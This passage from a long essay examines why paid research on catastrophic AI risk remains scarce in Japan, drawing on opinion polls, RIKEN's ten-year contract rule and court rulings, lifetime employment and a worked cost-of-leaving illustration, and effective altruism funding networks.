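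However, about half the participants, and 60% of those in Japan, came from online forums for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. The last column excludes them. The published breakdown has misplaced labels, but once these are corrected, the figures reproduce every national average. Without the forum members, Japan moves from third least negative on social influence to third most negative. The study therefore does not support the idea that ordinary Japanese people are unusually relaxed about robots, though the remaining 54 Japanese participants, recruited through universities, are too few to settle the matter.

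Other results are mixed. In a study of robots' appearance, Bartneck (2008) found that Americans liked the robots more on average than Japanese participants did, and that Japanese participants strongly preferred conventional robots to lifelike androids. *Differences on Social Acceptance of Humanoid Robots between Japan and the UK* (Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn) found that British people were more negative about humanoid robots than Japanese people were.

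*A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (Diana, Kawahara and colleagues, 2022) compared people's answers on a questionnaire with their results on a test of how quickly they paired robots or humans with good and bad words. Among the 320 Japanese and Dutch participants who finished both parts, the Japanese gave warmer answers on the questionnaire. On the reaction test, both groups moderately preferred humans, with no evidence of a difference between them. Diana and colleagues note that people who are unsure of their own attitude may give the most popular answer. In Japan, this could mean repeating the stereotype.

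None of these studies included questions about superintelligence, and someone who enjoys talking to a robot dog may still worry about an AI system that can outthink every government.

### How worried is Japan about AI?

Polls about AI are more relevant. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries. Interviewers asked how "the increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life makes you feel".

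| Country | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| Britain | 39% | 46% | 13% |
| Median of 25 countries | 34% | 42% | 16% |
| Germany | 29% | 53% | 17% |
| Japan | 28% | 55% | 16% |
| South Korea | 16% | 61% | 22% |

Japanese people are somewhat less worried about AI than people in the median country and much less worried than Americans. This is the best polling evidence for the cultural explanation, but Japanese people are also no more excited about AI than the median, and their answers are almost identical to those in Germany, which has no Shinto tradition. Ignorance can't explain the result either, because 53% of Japanese respondents said they had heard or read a lot about AI, the highest share of any country in the survey.

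The Sasakawa Peace Foundation article uses another international survey, a 2024 poll by the research company Ipsos with about 1,000 respondents in Japan, to argue that the Japanese are strikingly pessimistic about AI, more like people in several Western countries than like their Asian neighbours. It attributes this to a weak economy, distrust of institutions and low use of AI. Part of the pessimism may come from the way people answer surveys, though. *Public Opinion* (2026), from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), puts Japan among the countries least likely to agree with any of its statements about AI, hopeful or fearful. Low scores for both excitement and nervousness could therefore reflect a reluctance to agree.

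In Japanese polls from 2026, attitudes to AI varied widely depending on the question. In a poll by the newspaper Yomiuri Shimbun, 91% feared manipulation through AI-generated misinformation, according to *91 Prozent der Menschen in Japan fürchten Manipulation durch KI‑generierte Falschinformationen* (Ziegler, 2026). A government survey found that 70% were positive about AI in healthcare, according to the Egyptian news report *70% باليابان ينظرون بصورة إيجابية لاستخدام الذكاء الاصطناعي في الرعاية الصحية* (Al-Shorouk, 2026). *1 in 4 Believes AI Could Replace Friends, Family* (Jiji Press, 2026) reports that 24.9% expect more advanced AI to replace their friends and families, while 65.1% do not.

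These questions are about daily life, false information, medicine and companionship. They don't measure how many people expect a superintelligence to be benevolent, which the cultural explanation depends on. Still, the answers make it hard to say that Japan is simply unafraid of AI.

### Does public worry produce researchers?

Even a large difference in public opinion might have little effect on how much research a country does. In the Pew survey, Italians were as worried as Americans, and Australians, Brazilians and Greeks were almost as worried, yet much of the research on catastrophic risk happens in the United States and Britain. The field is also so small worldwide that everyone working in it could come from a minority with unusual views. Public opinion may influence politicians and funders more, because they have to justify what they spend.

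Evidence about Japanese researchers is scarcer. A weekend of talks at the 2023 conference left most of those surveyed feeling that alignment was urgent. Even with such a friendly audience, that result would be surprising if deep religious assumptions had prevented this concern.

Culture also does not easily explain the growth since 2023, because Shinto did not change when ChatGPT came out. Godsoe's version explains it better. One commenter in the same discussion predicted that AI risks would become more persuasive as they became more concrete, and people can now watch AI systems do things that used to appear only in thought experiments. This happened everywhere, however, so it explains why interest in Japan grew but not why paid work stayed so scarce.

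If cultural distance were the main obstacle to funding, Post-Singularity Symbiosis should have attracted funding more easily than imported alignment research. Japanese researchers developed it and published in Japanese, and they promise coexistence instead of control. The work has continued through the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), where researchers now discuss ideas such as an "AI immune system". ALIGN's *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* describes this as some AIs monitoring and controlling rogue ones. The council of ALIGN's new Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter includes academics from Kyoto, Hokkaido and Keio universities. Yet Yamakawa's *Greetings on the Establishment of "Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter"* (2026) invites readers to contribute money, and Koskinen's count from the same year shows ALIGN with almost no money.

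## RIKEN, the universities and the academic job market

ALIGN has almost no money of its own, but universities and research institutes employ several of its leaders. In 2024 Takahashi had posts at Keio University and RIKEN, and Yamakawa was a principal researcher at the University of Tokyo. Few other Japanese academics use their positions to work on catastrophic AI risk. One explanation is that academic careers in Japan give junior researchers little freedom to take up a new subject.

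### One professor, one laboratory

For much of the twentieth century, Japan's national universities divided their departments into *koza*, or chairs. A chair had one full professor, one assistant professor and one or more assistants, and the government gave posts and money to the chair as a unit. The professor decided what the group studied and usually chose the assistants, often former students. In 2007 the government dropped the chair from its standards for universities and gave junior faculty formal independence in their research.

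Many departments no longer use the chair system but still have laboratories run by a single professor. A science or engineering student typically joins a laboratory in the last undergraduate year and stays for a master's degree. A doctoral applicant from outside normally has to find a professor willing to take them on before applying.

A student who wants to study whether AI systems deceive their developers needs a professor who thinks this is a sensible thesis topic. If nobody in the department does, the student can pick another topic or leave. Departments that hire their own graduates are slower to gain such professors, because those graduates tend to know what the department already teaches.

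Professors are much freer to choose their research topics. In an early online discussion of AI safety in Japan, one student wrote that their supervisor had come across two well-known safety papers through Japanese websites and was letting the student give presentations on the subject. But the student suspected that most professors were unwilling or unable to change their focus.

Japan also has few doctoral students for a new field to recruit. Enrolment had been falling since 2003, according to a 2022 news report carried by Abachy. The number of people starting a doctorate fell from about 18,000 in 2003 to about 14,400 in 2022, then recovered to nearly 16,000 in 2024. Foreign staff do not fill the gap, since they make up only about one in twenty full-time university teachers.

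After the doctorate, most researchers spend years in fixed-term posts with no promise of renewal. By the late 2010s, nearly two-thirds of national-university teachers under 40 were on fixed terms, while most of their older colleagues had permanent jobs.

These posts leave less time to change subject than their length suggests. In 2026 RIKEN advertised about 70 three-year postdoctoral positions in fields including AI. Academic recruitment is slow. RIKEN's call for new laboratory heads, for example, came out in May 2026 for jobs starting between July and December 2027. To have a job with that much notice lined up when the contract ends, a postdoc would have to apply about a year and a half into it. Someone moving from image recognition to alignment would spend part of that time reading, so it is safer to keep publishing on image recognition.

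### The ten-year rule

In April 2013 Japan changed its labour law to stop employers from renewing fixed-term contracts indefinitely. Anyone who has worked for the same employer on such contracts for more than five years can now apply for a permanent one, and the employer cannot refuse. Parliament soon raised the limit to ten years for researchers and many university teachers. Converting to a permanent contract only removes the end date. Pay and duties can stay the same, and conversion does not make a postdoc a professor.

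An employer that doesn't want more permanent staff can end the contract just before the limit. The Science Council of Japan recalled that expert members of a government science council had raised concerns about the law as early as May 2012, in a statement translated in General Union's *2022/7/12 Statement by Science Council of Japan on "Mass Dismissal"* (2022). The ten years started in April 2013, so the first large group would reach the limit at the end of March 2023. The Japan Times (2022) reported that national universities and public institutes were already letting researchers go, including a research assistant at Kyushu University.

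Japan's national research institutes had some choice about whether to limit contracts to ten years. The Japanese Communist Party (2022) collected their policies. The institute for communications technology barred contracts beyond ten years unless its president approved them in advance. The large institute for industrial science listed no such limit in its reply and said it based renewals on ability, workload and budget.

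### RIKEN in March 2023

RIKEN became the best-known case. Its work rules limited research staff to ten years, and its union said that nearly 80% of researchers and clerical workers were on fixed-term contracts. In March 2022 the union warned that about 600 people would lose their jobs a year later, which would endanger 60 research projects, according to Japan Press Weekly's *Layoffs of 600 RIKEN researchers may engender 60 leading innovative studies* (2022). Japan Press Weekly is a Communist Party publication, and the party had campaigned alongside the union. Management had withdrawn an earlier round of planned dismissals after a Communist member raised them in parliament in 2018, Japan Press Weekly also reported.

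RIKEN's own count was lower, at 380 people with contracts due to end in March 2023 (RIKEN, 2022). Of these, 203 were on finishing projects and came under the ten-year rule or similar provisions. The other 177 worked in 42 laboratories about to close. An average of 170 researchers a year had left at the end of their terms over the previous three years, so even management expected more than twice the usual number.

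In the same announcement, RIKEN gave some of the 380 a way to stay. It abolished its limit on total employment, opened applications for 175 posts and planned to hire around 200 researchers and engineers. It also allowed its president to keep people in exceptional cases and set aside up to 50 jobs in research management and support. Fewer than 380 people therefore left, but the changes did not satisfy the union, which went on strike in March 2023.

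National estimates also varied. *Nature* put the number of researchers at risk at about 3,100, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Japanese Scientists Face Mass Job Loss Crisis*. Tomoko Tamura, a Communist member of the upper house, thought it could be as high as 4,500. After the deadline, the education ministry surveyed 847 universities and other institutions, and the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) published a translated report of the results.

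| What was counted | Who counted | People |
|---|---|---|
| RIKEN staff at risk, March 2022 | RIKEN's union | about 600 |
| RIKEN contracts due to end, September 2022 | RIKEN | 380 |
| Researchers at risk in Japan, 2022 | *Nature* | about 3,100 |
| Researchers at risk in Japan, 2022 | Tamura | up to 4,500 |
| Contracts that had ended in Japan, April 2023 | education ministry | 2,420 |

The ministry found that 12,397 people had reached the ten-year mark. About 80% of them had gained a route to permanent employment, but only 511 had signed a permanent contract by then. Of the 2,420 whose contracts had ended, 425 had reached retirement age, 458 had found another job and 139 had not. The institutions did not know what had happened to the remaining 1,398.

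The result was much better than the warnings had suggested, but it may understate the rule's effect because the survey missed people whose employers had let them go a year or two before the deadline. A ministry official credited the institutions with keeping most people despite very tight budgets. Keeping them used up money, which, according to the report, was likely to make conversion harder for the next group.

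### What the courts have decided

Courts of Japan's *地位確認等請求事件* (2024) is the judgment in a lawsuit brought by a RIKEN team leader, a biologist who joined in 2011 and worked on one-year contracts that RIKEN renewed eleven times. In October 2021 RIKEN told the biologist that the team would close in March 2023. It later offered a post as a senior scientist in another team, using the president's new power to keep people on. The biologist accepted under protest and stayed in the same rooms, but with fewer technicians and a smaller budget. Base pay fell from about 1 million yen a month to about 717,000, partly offset by an allowance of 89,000.

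The researcher argued that RIKEN's plan listed the work until March 2025 and that a public research grant ran for the same period. The Saitama District Court rejected the claim in December 2024. It held that a research plan does not guarantee that any particular project will continue. It also held that the grant gave no reason to expect RIKEN to renew the contract, because the money came from another body and went to the researcher personally. The job advertisement and every contract had also stated a limit. A researcher in Japan can therefore win several years of funding for a new subject and still lose the post needed to do the work.

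Other rulings have favoured employers in some cases and staff in others. In October 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that a private university had acted unlawfully by letting a professor's contract lapse after closing the research centre where the professor worked. Nogawa (2026), in *大学教員に対する雇止めの適法性* ("The lawfulness of not renewing university teachers' contracts"), notes that the university had renewed this contract only once. The RIKEN team leader lost after eleven renewals, so length of service alone does not determine the outcome.

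Courts have also had to decide which university teachers must wait ten years instead of five for the right to a permanent contract. General Union's *Tokyo High Court* reports that a lecturer in German at Senshu University won that right after five years. The university had argued that the lecturer's research background made the longer limit apply. In January 2023, the Osaka High Court overturned a ruling in favour of Hagoromo International University, according to Tsurusaki (2024) in *社会法判例研究（第79回）*. The Supreme Court then sided with the university in October 2024. Kanki and Tominaga (2025) put the case first in their review, *労働判例この1年の争点* ("Issues in the past year's labour cases"). Most recently, the Osaka High Court declared in May 2026 that four claimants had permanent contracts (*地位確認等請求控訴事件*, 2026). They earned between about 33,000 and 167,000 yen a month, which suggests part-time work,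 so the ruling may not help full-time researchers much.

RIKEN also faced questions from members of parliament in May 2023 about a former unit leader whose job had ended, although RIKEN had received a subsidy under a government scheme for outstanding young researchers. After a three-month investigation, three outside investigators found nothing that amounted to fraud or impropriety, but they criticised RIKEN for repeating inaccurate statements in its yearly reports on the subsidy. RIKEN's president reported these findings in Gonokami (2023), *卓越研究員に関する事案の調査委員会の調査報告を受けて*.

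### The same rules produced trustworthy machine learning

These employment rules apply to every subject, so they can explain the lack of work on catastrophic risk only if newcomers to that subject suffer more from them.

Japan produced plenty of research on trustworthy machine learning under the same rules. Professors could move into topics such as fairness and privacy from statistics or computer security, where they already had students and a reputation. Laboratories can evidently take up a new subject when a senior researcher sees it as close to their existing work.

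Moving into research on catastrophic risk may have been harder. When the field's main texts were forum essays, a junior researcher would have struggled to turn them into a paper that a Japanese hiring committee would value. This is less of a problem now. Researchers can study how language models reason or mislead their users in experiments that take months, and the main machine-learning conferences accept the results. Shiba AI Lab has presented work at two of them with almost no money. A fixed-term researcher could do the same and have results to show before the contract ran out. Slow theoretical work is still a career risk, as it is in most subjects.

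The best evidence of a problem specific to this field is that AI Safety Tokyo publicly appealed for university staff to supervise doctoral students. The group has members at several universities and would hardly need to advertise if supervisors were easy to find, but it does not report how many students had looked for one and failed. Its web page, AI Safety 東京, compares its seminars to the introductory safety course "that your university doesn't offer yet". The appeal also asked companies to offer jobs, and the group wrote that its mid-career members care more about job security than students do. Many of them would be giving up a permanent job for a doctorate followed by a fixed-term post.

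Some supervisors do offer AI safety as a subject. In 2024, Wei offered it to applicants at Kochi University of Technology in *Exploring AI Safety via Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Wei works mainly on game-playing AI that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding good outcomes. This work is connected to safety because developers use a version of the method to make language models follow human preferences. The proposed applications were games and science, so the resulting thesis might have little to do with catastrophe. Tohoku University's Society and AI Research Division goes further and lists alignment among its subjects.

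There is interest at the University of Tokyo too. AI Safety 東京 lists among its members André Röhm, an associate professor there who works on information physics, and Shun Yoshizawa, a doctoral student. In December 2025 one of the university's policy laboratories co-hosted a symposium on US and Japanese views of the risks from frontier AI, according to the University of Tokyo's *The Next AI Security Challenge* (2025). The laboratory had held one on AI security the year before. A symposium does not fund three years of research, but it suggests that an academic in Tokyo can discuss these risks in public without embarrassment.

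AI Safety Tokyo noticed the same change during its first year. It reported good relations with Japanese academics, especially those who study artificial life, and wrote that people were starting to see safety as a legitimate research topic. It had a reason to say so, because it was asking for funding based on that year's work. Still, the claim is consistent with the spread of safety papers at the conferences where these academics publish.

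Japan seems to lack a laboratory that works mainly on catastrophic risk and can pay several salaries. None of the groups Koskinen lists is a university laboratory. Takahashi works on alignment alongside computational biology and the use of AI and robots in science, and the jobs at RIKEN are in those areas. The only job known to have followed the 2023 conference was at a company, Araya, where a research team leader works on alignment, according to Le Wagon's *What does AI safety actually look like?*.

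Koskinen's post names funding, retention, public awareness and the workings of J-AISI as the community's main obstacles, and does not blame academic hiring. The omission is only weak evidence that universities don't matter, because an appeal to donors naturally focuses on problems that donations can solve. Koskinen is also a software engineer and may know less about doctoral supervision than about the finances of volunteer groups.

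Academics in the United States, Britain and Canada also depend on senior colleagues and short contracts, so these conditions alone may not explain why the field stayed small in Japan. Many of the AI safety organisations in those three countries, however, are independent non-profits, as Takahashi pointed out in the 2024 talk. A young researcher there who could not find a sympathetic professor might find a job outside the university. If the field grew partly outside the universities, Japan's main disadvantage may be its lack of such jobs.

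Japan's academic system probably delayed the field by making it hard for students to specialise early. This would have mattered much less if employers outside academia had been hiring. The roughly 60 people in Japan who do this research unpaid already have topics and colleagues, and a professor's approval would not give most of them a salary.

### New money for universities and laboratory heads

Recent reforms address several of these problems, although none was designed for AI safety. The largest is a 10 trillion yen university endowment fund, whose returns support a few selected universities. Tohoku University was the first to be selected, in 2024. It plans to replace its remaining chairs with about 1,800 independent research groups, roughly double the present number. More researchers there could then choose their own subject, including alignment.

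In June 2025 the government also announced a 100 billion yen package to attract researchers from abroad, as cuts in the United States were making many scientists look for work elsewhere. This could help the foreign safety researchers who now leave the field in Japan because they lack a salary. But the education ministry has decided that, from 2027, its main doctoral funding scheme will pay living costs only for Japanese students, which will make Japan less attractive to foreigners starting their careers.

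Some of the new public money is for research related to catastrophic AI risk, though the funders don't quite name the subject. JST's *Symbiotic AI Interdisciplinary System* is a grant area for research on how humans and AI can coexist and work together. JST asks applicants to consider reliability, fairness and safety. The area is broad enough that Yamakawa's ideas about symbiosis might fit, but a project on customer-service software would fit too. RIKEN has a more specific aim in its 2027 call for research engineers. It wants people with skills in mathematics and computing to speed up scientific research, including through its "AI for Science" programme.

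RIKEN's scheme for early-career laboratory heads is more open. RIKEN (2026) invites researchers to pursue their own plans in fields that include AI, the social sciences and work across the two. A team leader receives an average of 30 million yen a year for research, in addition to a salary. Koskinen estimates that employing a mid-career researcher in Japan costs about 9.75 million yen a year, including overheads, so the research budget would pay for three if it all went on staff. With the leader, that would make four full-time jobs, compared with the 2.5 that Koskinen counted across all of Japan's AI safety groups.

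An applicant would compete with physicists, chemists and biologists, and might have to spend much of the budget on computing. The appointment lasts at most seven years, so a team that started in late 2027 would need another source of salaries by 2034.

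## Large companies and lifetime employment

Engineers at large Japanese companies usually have permanent jobs, unlike most young RIKEN researchers. Under lifetime employment, large firms hire graduates and keep them until retirement, with pay rising by seniority. This could explain why so few people in Japan do paid research on catastrophic AI risk. People may learn enough to work on the problem but be unwilling to give up a permanent job for a short grant.

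### What an employee gives up by leaving

Large companies recruit students before they graduate, and the new recruits start together in April. They join without being hired for a particular job, and often learn their first assignment only later. *Long-term Employment in Japan* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2026) describes the rest of the arrangement as an unwritten bargain in which the firm offers security and the employee stays in return. Very few workers have "lifetime" employment in the literal sense, so economists usually study whether people stay for ten years or more.

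Pay that rises with seniority gives employees one reason to stay. Japan's main trade union confederation, Rengo (2025), calculates that an extra year of age and service adds 3,782 yen a month to average pay, or 4,562 yen at firms with at least 1,000 employees. Each increase is small, about 55,000 yen a year at a large firm, but the increases accumulate over a career.

The retirement allowance, often a lump sum, rises steeply with length of service. About three-quarters of firms offer retirement benefits, and about nine in ten large ones do, according to labour ministry figures. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government surveyed the city's smaller firms in 2022 and calculated that a typical university graduate would receive 1.1 million yen if they resigned after ten years, 3.4 million if they resigned after twenty, and 10.9 million if they stayed until retirement.

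Employers also decide who works where. An engineer who becomes interested in alignment can't simply move to it, and a manager can later transfer them out of AI altogether. This power has limits. In June 2025, the Tokyo District Court ruled against an employer that had ordered an employee to work at another organisation. It found that the employer had shown no business need, had not considered who should go and had left the employee no way to return. The journal issue that carries the Institute of Labour Administration's survey of typical pay, *2025年度モデル賃金・年収調査* (2025), covers the ruling and also discusses whether a company may transfer a recruit soon after guaranteeing them a particular department.

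Employees can try research on catastrophic risk without resigning by doing it as side work, but some companies require permission. In September 2025 the Institute of Labour Administration's journal discussed whether a firm could require permission only from employees under 30, to keep them from answering adverts for criminal jobs. This suggests that some employers are fairly relaxed about side work by older staff. Even so, a reading group is easier to fit into evenings and weekends than a long series of experiments.

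### How long people stay

JILPT, a government institute for labour research, publishes international comparisons of job tenure. The table below combines its *第3-13-1表 勤続年数別雇用者割合* (2026) ("employees by length of service") and *第3-13-2表 性別・年齢階級別勤続年数* (2026) ("length of service by sex and age"). All figures are for 2024.

| | Japan | Germany | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With their employer for under a year | 8.6% | 16.1% | 22.2% | 28.4% |
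| With their employer for ten years or more | 46.6% | 36.8% | 26.3% | 22.8% |
| Average time with employer | 12.4 years | 10.0 years | 3.9 years (median) | 6.4 years |

Japan's figures leave out part-time workers, which makes its tenure look longer. The American figure is a median, which is lower than an average would be because a few very long careers pull an average up. Japan's older workforce doesn't fully explain the gap with Germany. Among people aged 25 to 54, the average was 11.5 years in Japan and 8.4 in Germany, according to JILPT's previous edition (2025). Long service is also common in Italy, where 44.3% of employees have been with their employer for at least ten years.

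Few people in Japan change jobs in any given year. The Statistics Bureau's email bulletin *統計メールニュース No.1836* (2026) counts 3.3 million job changers in 2025 among 68.2 million people in work, or 4.8%. Another 10.2 million wanted to change jobs or take a second one, which the Bureau describes as the highest number since comparable records began in 2013. This count does not separate people who wanted to leave their jobs from those who only wanted extra work. The number had fallen to 9.7 million by the second quarter of 2026, while the number of people who had changed jobs was the same as a year earlier (*統計メールニュース No.1886*, 2026).

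Mid-career hiring is nevertheless common. In 2025, 2.26 million people moved from another job into full-time work with no end date, compared with 770,000 who came straight from education, according to detailed figures from the labour ministry's survey of employment trends (*令和７（2025）年雇用動向調査結果の概況*, 2026). These totals include small employers, which may depend less on graduate recruitment than large ones, but a 35-year-old who leaves a company can still find permanent work.

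### Who still has a job for life?

Kambayashi and Kato tested the common belief that lifetime employment is disappearing, using a government survey of more than a million people. They took the share of the population with a given age and length of service, and the share ten years later who were ten years older and had ten more years at the same employer. They divided the second share by the first to get the proportion who had stayed.

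In Japan, about 80% of university-educated men in their thirties and early forties who had been with an employer for at least five years were still there a decade later. That proportion has hardly changed since the 1980s, even through the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. An earlier study, *Long-Term Employment and Job Security over the Past 25 Years* (Kambayashi and Kato, 2017), found that men with this much service had much more stable jobs in Japan than in the United States.

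The decline in lifetime employment has been among young workers. In the 1980s, more than 70% of newly hired male graduates in their early twenties stayed with their employer for ten years, but in the decade to 2022 only about 30% did. Most graduates eventually find an employer they stay with long term. Of those who were in their late twenties and new to their employer in 2007, 58% stayed for the next ten years.

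Lifetime employment is therefore a poor explanation for the shortage of researchers in their twenties, an age when people elsewhere often enter the field. It could matter more for people in their thirties, who have more to lose and are the kind of experienced engineers a new research group would want. Those who stay don't necessarily feel trapped, since some like their jobs.

The reward for staying has also shrunk. A typical graduate at one of Tokyo's smaller firms received a retirement allowance of 12.0 million yen in 2018, according to a Tokyo Metropolitan Government survey. By 2022 the allowance had fallen by more than a million yen.

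### An illustration: one year's grant at 35

A hypothetical 35-year-old engineer has worked for one company since university and earns 6.5 million yen a year, Koskinen's estimate of average pay for a mid-career researcher in Japan. If the engineer resigns to take a one-year grant that fully replaces this salary, they lose no income that year but are worse off afterwards.

Suppose there is a 25% chance that the grant leads to lasting work in the field at the same pay. Otherwise, the engineer spends three months looking for a company job, losing 1.6 million yen in salary, and then earns 10% less than before for ten years.

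Leaving also reduces the retirement allowance. On the Tokyo figures, the engineer would receive about 1.7 million yen on resigning after 13 years, and about 6.9 million more at 60 after another 24 years at a similar firm. The total is 2.3 million yen less than the 10.9 million for staying with one employer throughout. For simplicity, the illustration includes this loss whether or not the grant leads to lasting work.

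The expected cost, with no adjustment for inflation or interest, is therefore:

lost allowance + chance of returning to a company × (salary lost while job-hunting + ten years of lower pay)

With the starting assumptions, this comes to 8.4 million yen, or about 15 months' pay. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the other two at their starting values.

| Assumption | Better case | Starting case | Worse case |
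|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the grant leads to lasting work | 75%: costs 4.3 million | 25%: costs 8.4 million | 0%: costs 10.4 million |
| Pay cut on returning to a company | none: costs 3.5 million | 10%: costs 8.4 million | 20%: costs 13.3 million |
| Lost retirement allowance | none: costs 6.1 million | 2.3 million: costs 8.4 million | 4.6 million: costs 10.7 million |

The engineer's pay on returning matters most. Even a 5% pay cut lasting ten years would cost about as much as the lost allowance. The chance of renewal matters second most, mainly because an engineer who isn't renewed would return to lower pay. If the engineer could return at the old salary, raising the chance of lasting work from zero to 75% would save only about 1.2 million yen.

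In a market where people change jobs often, the engineer might lose no allowance and take no pay cut. The expected cost would then be 1.2 million yen, about a seventh of the Japanese figure. Much of that difference depends on the assumed 10% pay cut, which may be too pessimistic. The labour ministry reports that among people aged 35 to 39 who changed jobs in 2025, 43.5% got a rise, 28.1% earned the same and 23.9% took a cut. But many of them probably had the next job arranged before they left, and an employer may value a year of independent research less than a year at a competitor.

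The illustration is too optimistic in another way. Grants in this field usually last six to twelve months, so one renewal only postpones the problem. Even with a 75% chance of renewal each time, the engineer would have a 32% chance of winning four in a row.

The engineer would also lose job security, which the calculation leaves out. At 35, the engineer belongs to the group with the most stable jobs in Japan. After returning, the engineer would be a recent mid-career hire, and Kambayashi and Kato found that such hires are less likely to stay with their employer for the next ten years.

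### AI Safety Tokyo's members and Shiba AI Lab

The concern for job security among AI Safety Tokyo's mid-career members may not support the lifetime-employment explanation, because people in their thirties and forties would probably feel the same way in London.

According to the group's founder, Blaine William Rogers, people came to the first year's seminars from Google, Amazon, the online retailer Rakuten, two universities and RIKEN. None of these is an old industrial company of the kind usually associated with lifetime employment. Employees of such old industrial companies may have felt too secure to look for another career, or seminars in English may have put them off.

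Rogers also counted at least four mid-career academics and professionals whom the group had drawn further into the field in its first year. One was working closely with ALIGN, a second was looking into moving to safety research, and a third was looking for engineering jobs on the safety teams of large AI companies. The fourth was starting an organisation to share good safety practice among AI companies. Rogers did not report how these plans turned out, but some experienced people were at least willing to consider moving.

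Two members of the group found jobs at Noeon Research, a Tokyo AI startup, though not as researchers. AI Safety 東京 lists one post in research communications and the other in operations and recruitment. One of the two was Rogers, who took the job before returning to Britain in late 2024.

Shiba AI Lab should be a better test, because its members already do technical research. Koskinen counts about 35 of them and believes the lab could employ full-time researchers if it had the money. How they earn a living is not documented. One engineer who does research with the lab works mainly at a startup that does work for J-AISI, but the other members could be students, company employees or people living on savings.

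If most of the 35 members have permanent jobs at large companies, a one-year grant might persuade few of them to leave, and lifetime employment could help explain their lack of pay. Students and people already at startups would lose much less by taking a grant, so if they are the majority, lifetime employment would have little to do with it. A short survey could settle this if it asked members about their current contracts and the shortest grant they would resign for.

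### Could they do this work inside a company?

Lifetime employment, like the university contract rules, affects research on every subject. Catastrophic risk may differ from a subject like image recognition, which an engineer can pursue without leaving the company, in that an engineer interested in it would usually have to resign unless the employer had a group for it.

Large companies would in some ways suit this research. They have computers, experienced staff and salaries that don't depend on grants. Managers' power to transfer staff could even help, since a company that wanted a team to study dangerous AI could assign twenty engineers to it without asking any of them to resign.

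Companies mostly use "safety" and "alignment" to mean making products behave well. SB Intuitions, a SoftBank company that builds language models, began joint research in February 2026 with NICT, Japan's national communications research institute. The partners plan to adjust models to fit human values and ethics, develop ways to measure the models' safety, and build filters for inappropriate language (NICT, 2026). The safety measurements could cover dangerous abilities, but the published outline doesn't mention them.

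LY Corporation, which runs the messaging service Line and Yahoo Japan, also works on alignment. Some of its researchers wrote an ICML paper with colleagues from the University of Tokyo and RIKEN, *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (Takakura, Wachi and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts from the problem that people want different and sometimes conflicting things from a model, and that adjusting it while it runs takes a lot of computing. Preventing a model from deceiving its developers is a different problem, though some techniques may overlap.

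Sony's closest work to catastrophic risk research is on interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers. Sony AI's *ICLR 2026 Roundup* includes it alongside video generation, audio tools and the theory of how neural networks reason. Researchers on catastrophic risk also study interpretability, because they hope to detect dangerous plans inside a model before it acts on them. Sony's researchers may therefore have relevant skills, but catastrophic risk is not among the roundup's topics.

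Koskinen's list of Japanese safety groups includes no team at NTT, NEC, Sony or Preferred Networks, a Tokyo AI company. This is only weak evidence that these companies have no such teams, because the list missed at least one startup doing relevant work and companies don't publish everything they study. If one of them has a substantial programme on catastrophic risk, it has had little visible effect on the rest of the Japanese field.

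Lifetime employment may hold back research on catastrophic AI risk mainly because large companies keep experienced engineers and give them little chance to work on it. These engineers can study fairness or chatbot safety without leaving their jobs, which fits Japan's long list of publications on trustworthy machine learning.

### Startups have persuaded people to move

Some Japanese AI researchers seem willing to leave secure jobs for startups. Sakana AI, a Tokyo startup founded by two former Google researchers, had ten people when it was nine months old, according to The Japan Times (2024). Its advertisement *プログラムマネージャー、RSI Lab* describes an expanding laboratory that wants more scientists and engineers in Tokyo.

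The founders are an imperfect test of lifetime employment, since Google is an American company and their reputations would have made it easy to find another job. An engineer leaving NEC after 13 years would be taking a bigger risk. Koskinen's account of why people avoid grants is better evidence. Some independent researchers found the insecurity of a grant too harsh compared with working at traditional companies "or well-paid startups". They preferred startups to grants even though a startup can fail and rarely promises a job for life.

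The labour ministry's survey also suggests that job security, pay and working conditions matter. Among men aged 35 to 39 who changed jobs in 2025, 12.7% left mainly because they worried about the company's future, 11.2% because of low pay and 11.1% because of hours or other working conditions. Only 5.5% left because the work did not interest them. The survey covers every occupation, and AI researchers may care more about their subject than most workers do. But people who move to a field for more interesting work, despite lower pay and less security, are changing jobs for one of the less common reasons.

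So far, few engineers at large companies have been offered jobs in this research. Koskinen, who is asking donors to fund such jobs, thinks Japanese groups could employ about 35 researchers in 2027, assuming enough people would accept. Until someone advertises several of these jobs, nobody can tell how many engineers would turn them down because of what they would lose by leaving their companies.

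The illustration suggests two ways to make such posts easier to accept. A three-year contract would give people time to build a record that other employers recognise. A leave of absence would help even more if the employer guaranteed the engineer's old job, salary and years of service. The engineer would then face no job search, pay cut or lost allowance, and the expected cost would fall from 8.4 million yen to almost nothing.

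## AI Safety Tokyo, effective altruism and the shortage of salaries

Someone would have to pay for a three-year contract. In the United States and Britain, much of the early money for research on catastrophic AI risk came from donors in effective altruism (EA), and many of the people they paid came from EA or the rationalist community. Both communities are small in Japan, so the field there may have had fewer recruits, less money or both.

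Unlike academic hiring and lifetime employment, a lack of EA donors would explain why research on catastrophic AI risk in particular stayed small. These donors fund research on catastrophe and have little interest in image recognition, so their absence would reduce catastrophe research much more than image recognition research.

### What the networks supplied elsewhere

In one of the movement's own surveys, people most often discovered EA through a personal referral. For AI safety, the next steps are often a campus group, a reading course and a fellowship under an experienced researcher. By the end of the fellowship, newcomers know people who can suggest a funder, read a draft application and vouch for them.

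The research training programme MATS shows how people trained by such a network go on to expand it. Its pilot had five participants. By mid-2024 it had supported 213 and was expanding to two cohorts of 90 a year. One of the original five, a physicist from Brisbane, went on to help run the programme, co-founded a shared office for safety researchers in London and by 2024 had a budget of $250,000 to give to promising projects. MATS had no participants from Japan at the time. It was accepting about 7% of applicants, so Japan would have needed about 14 applicants with average chances to expect one place.

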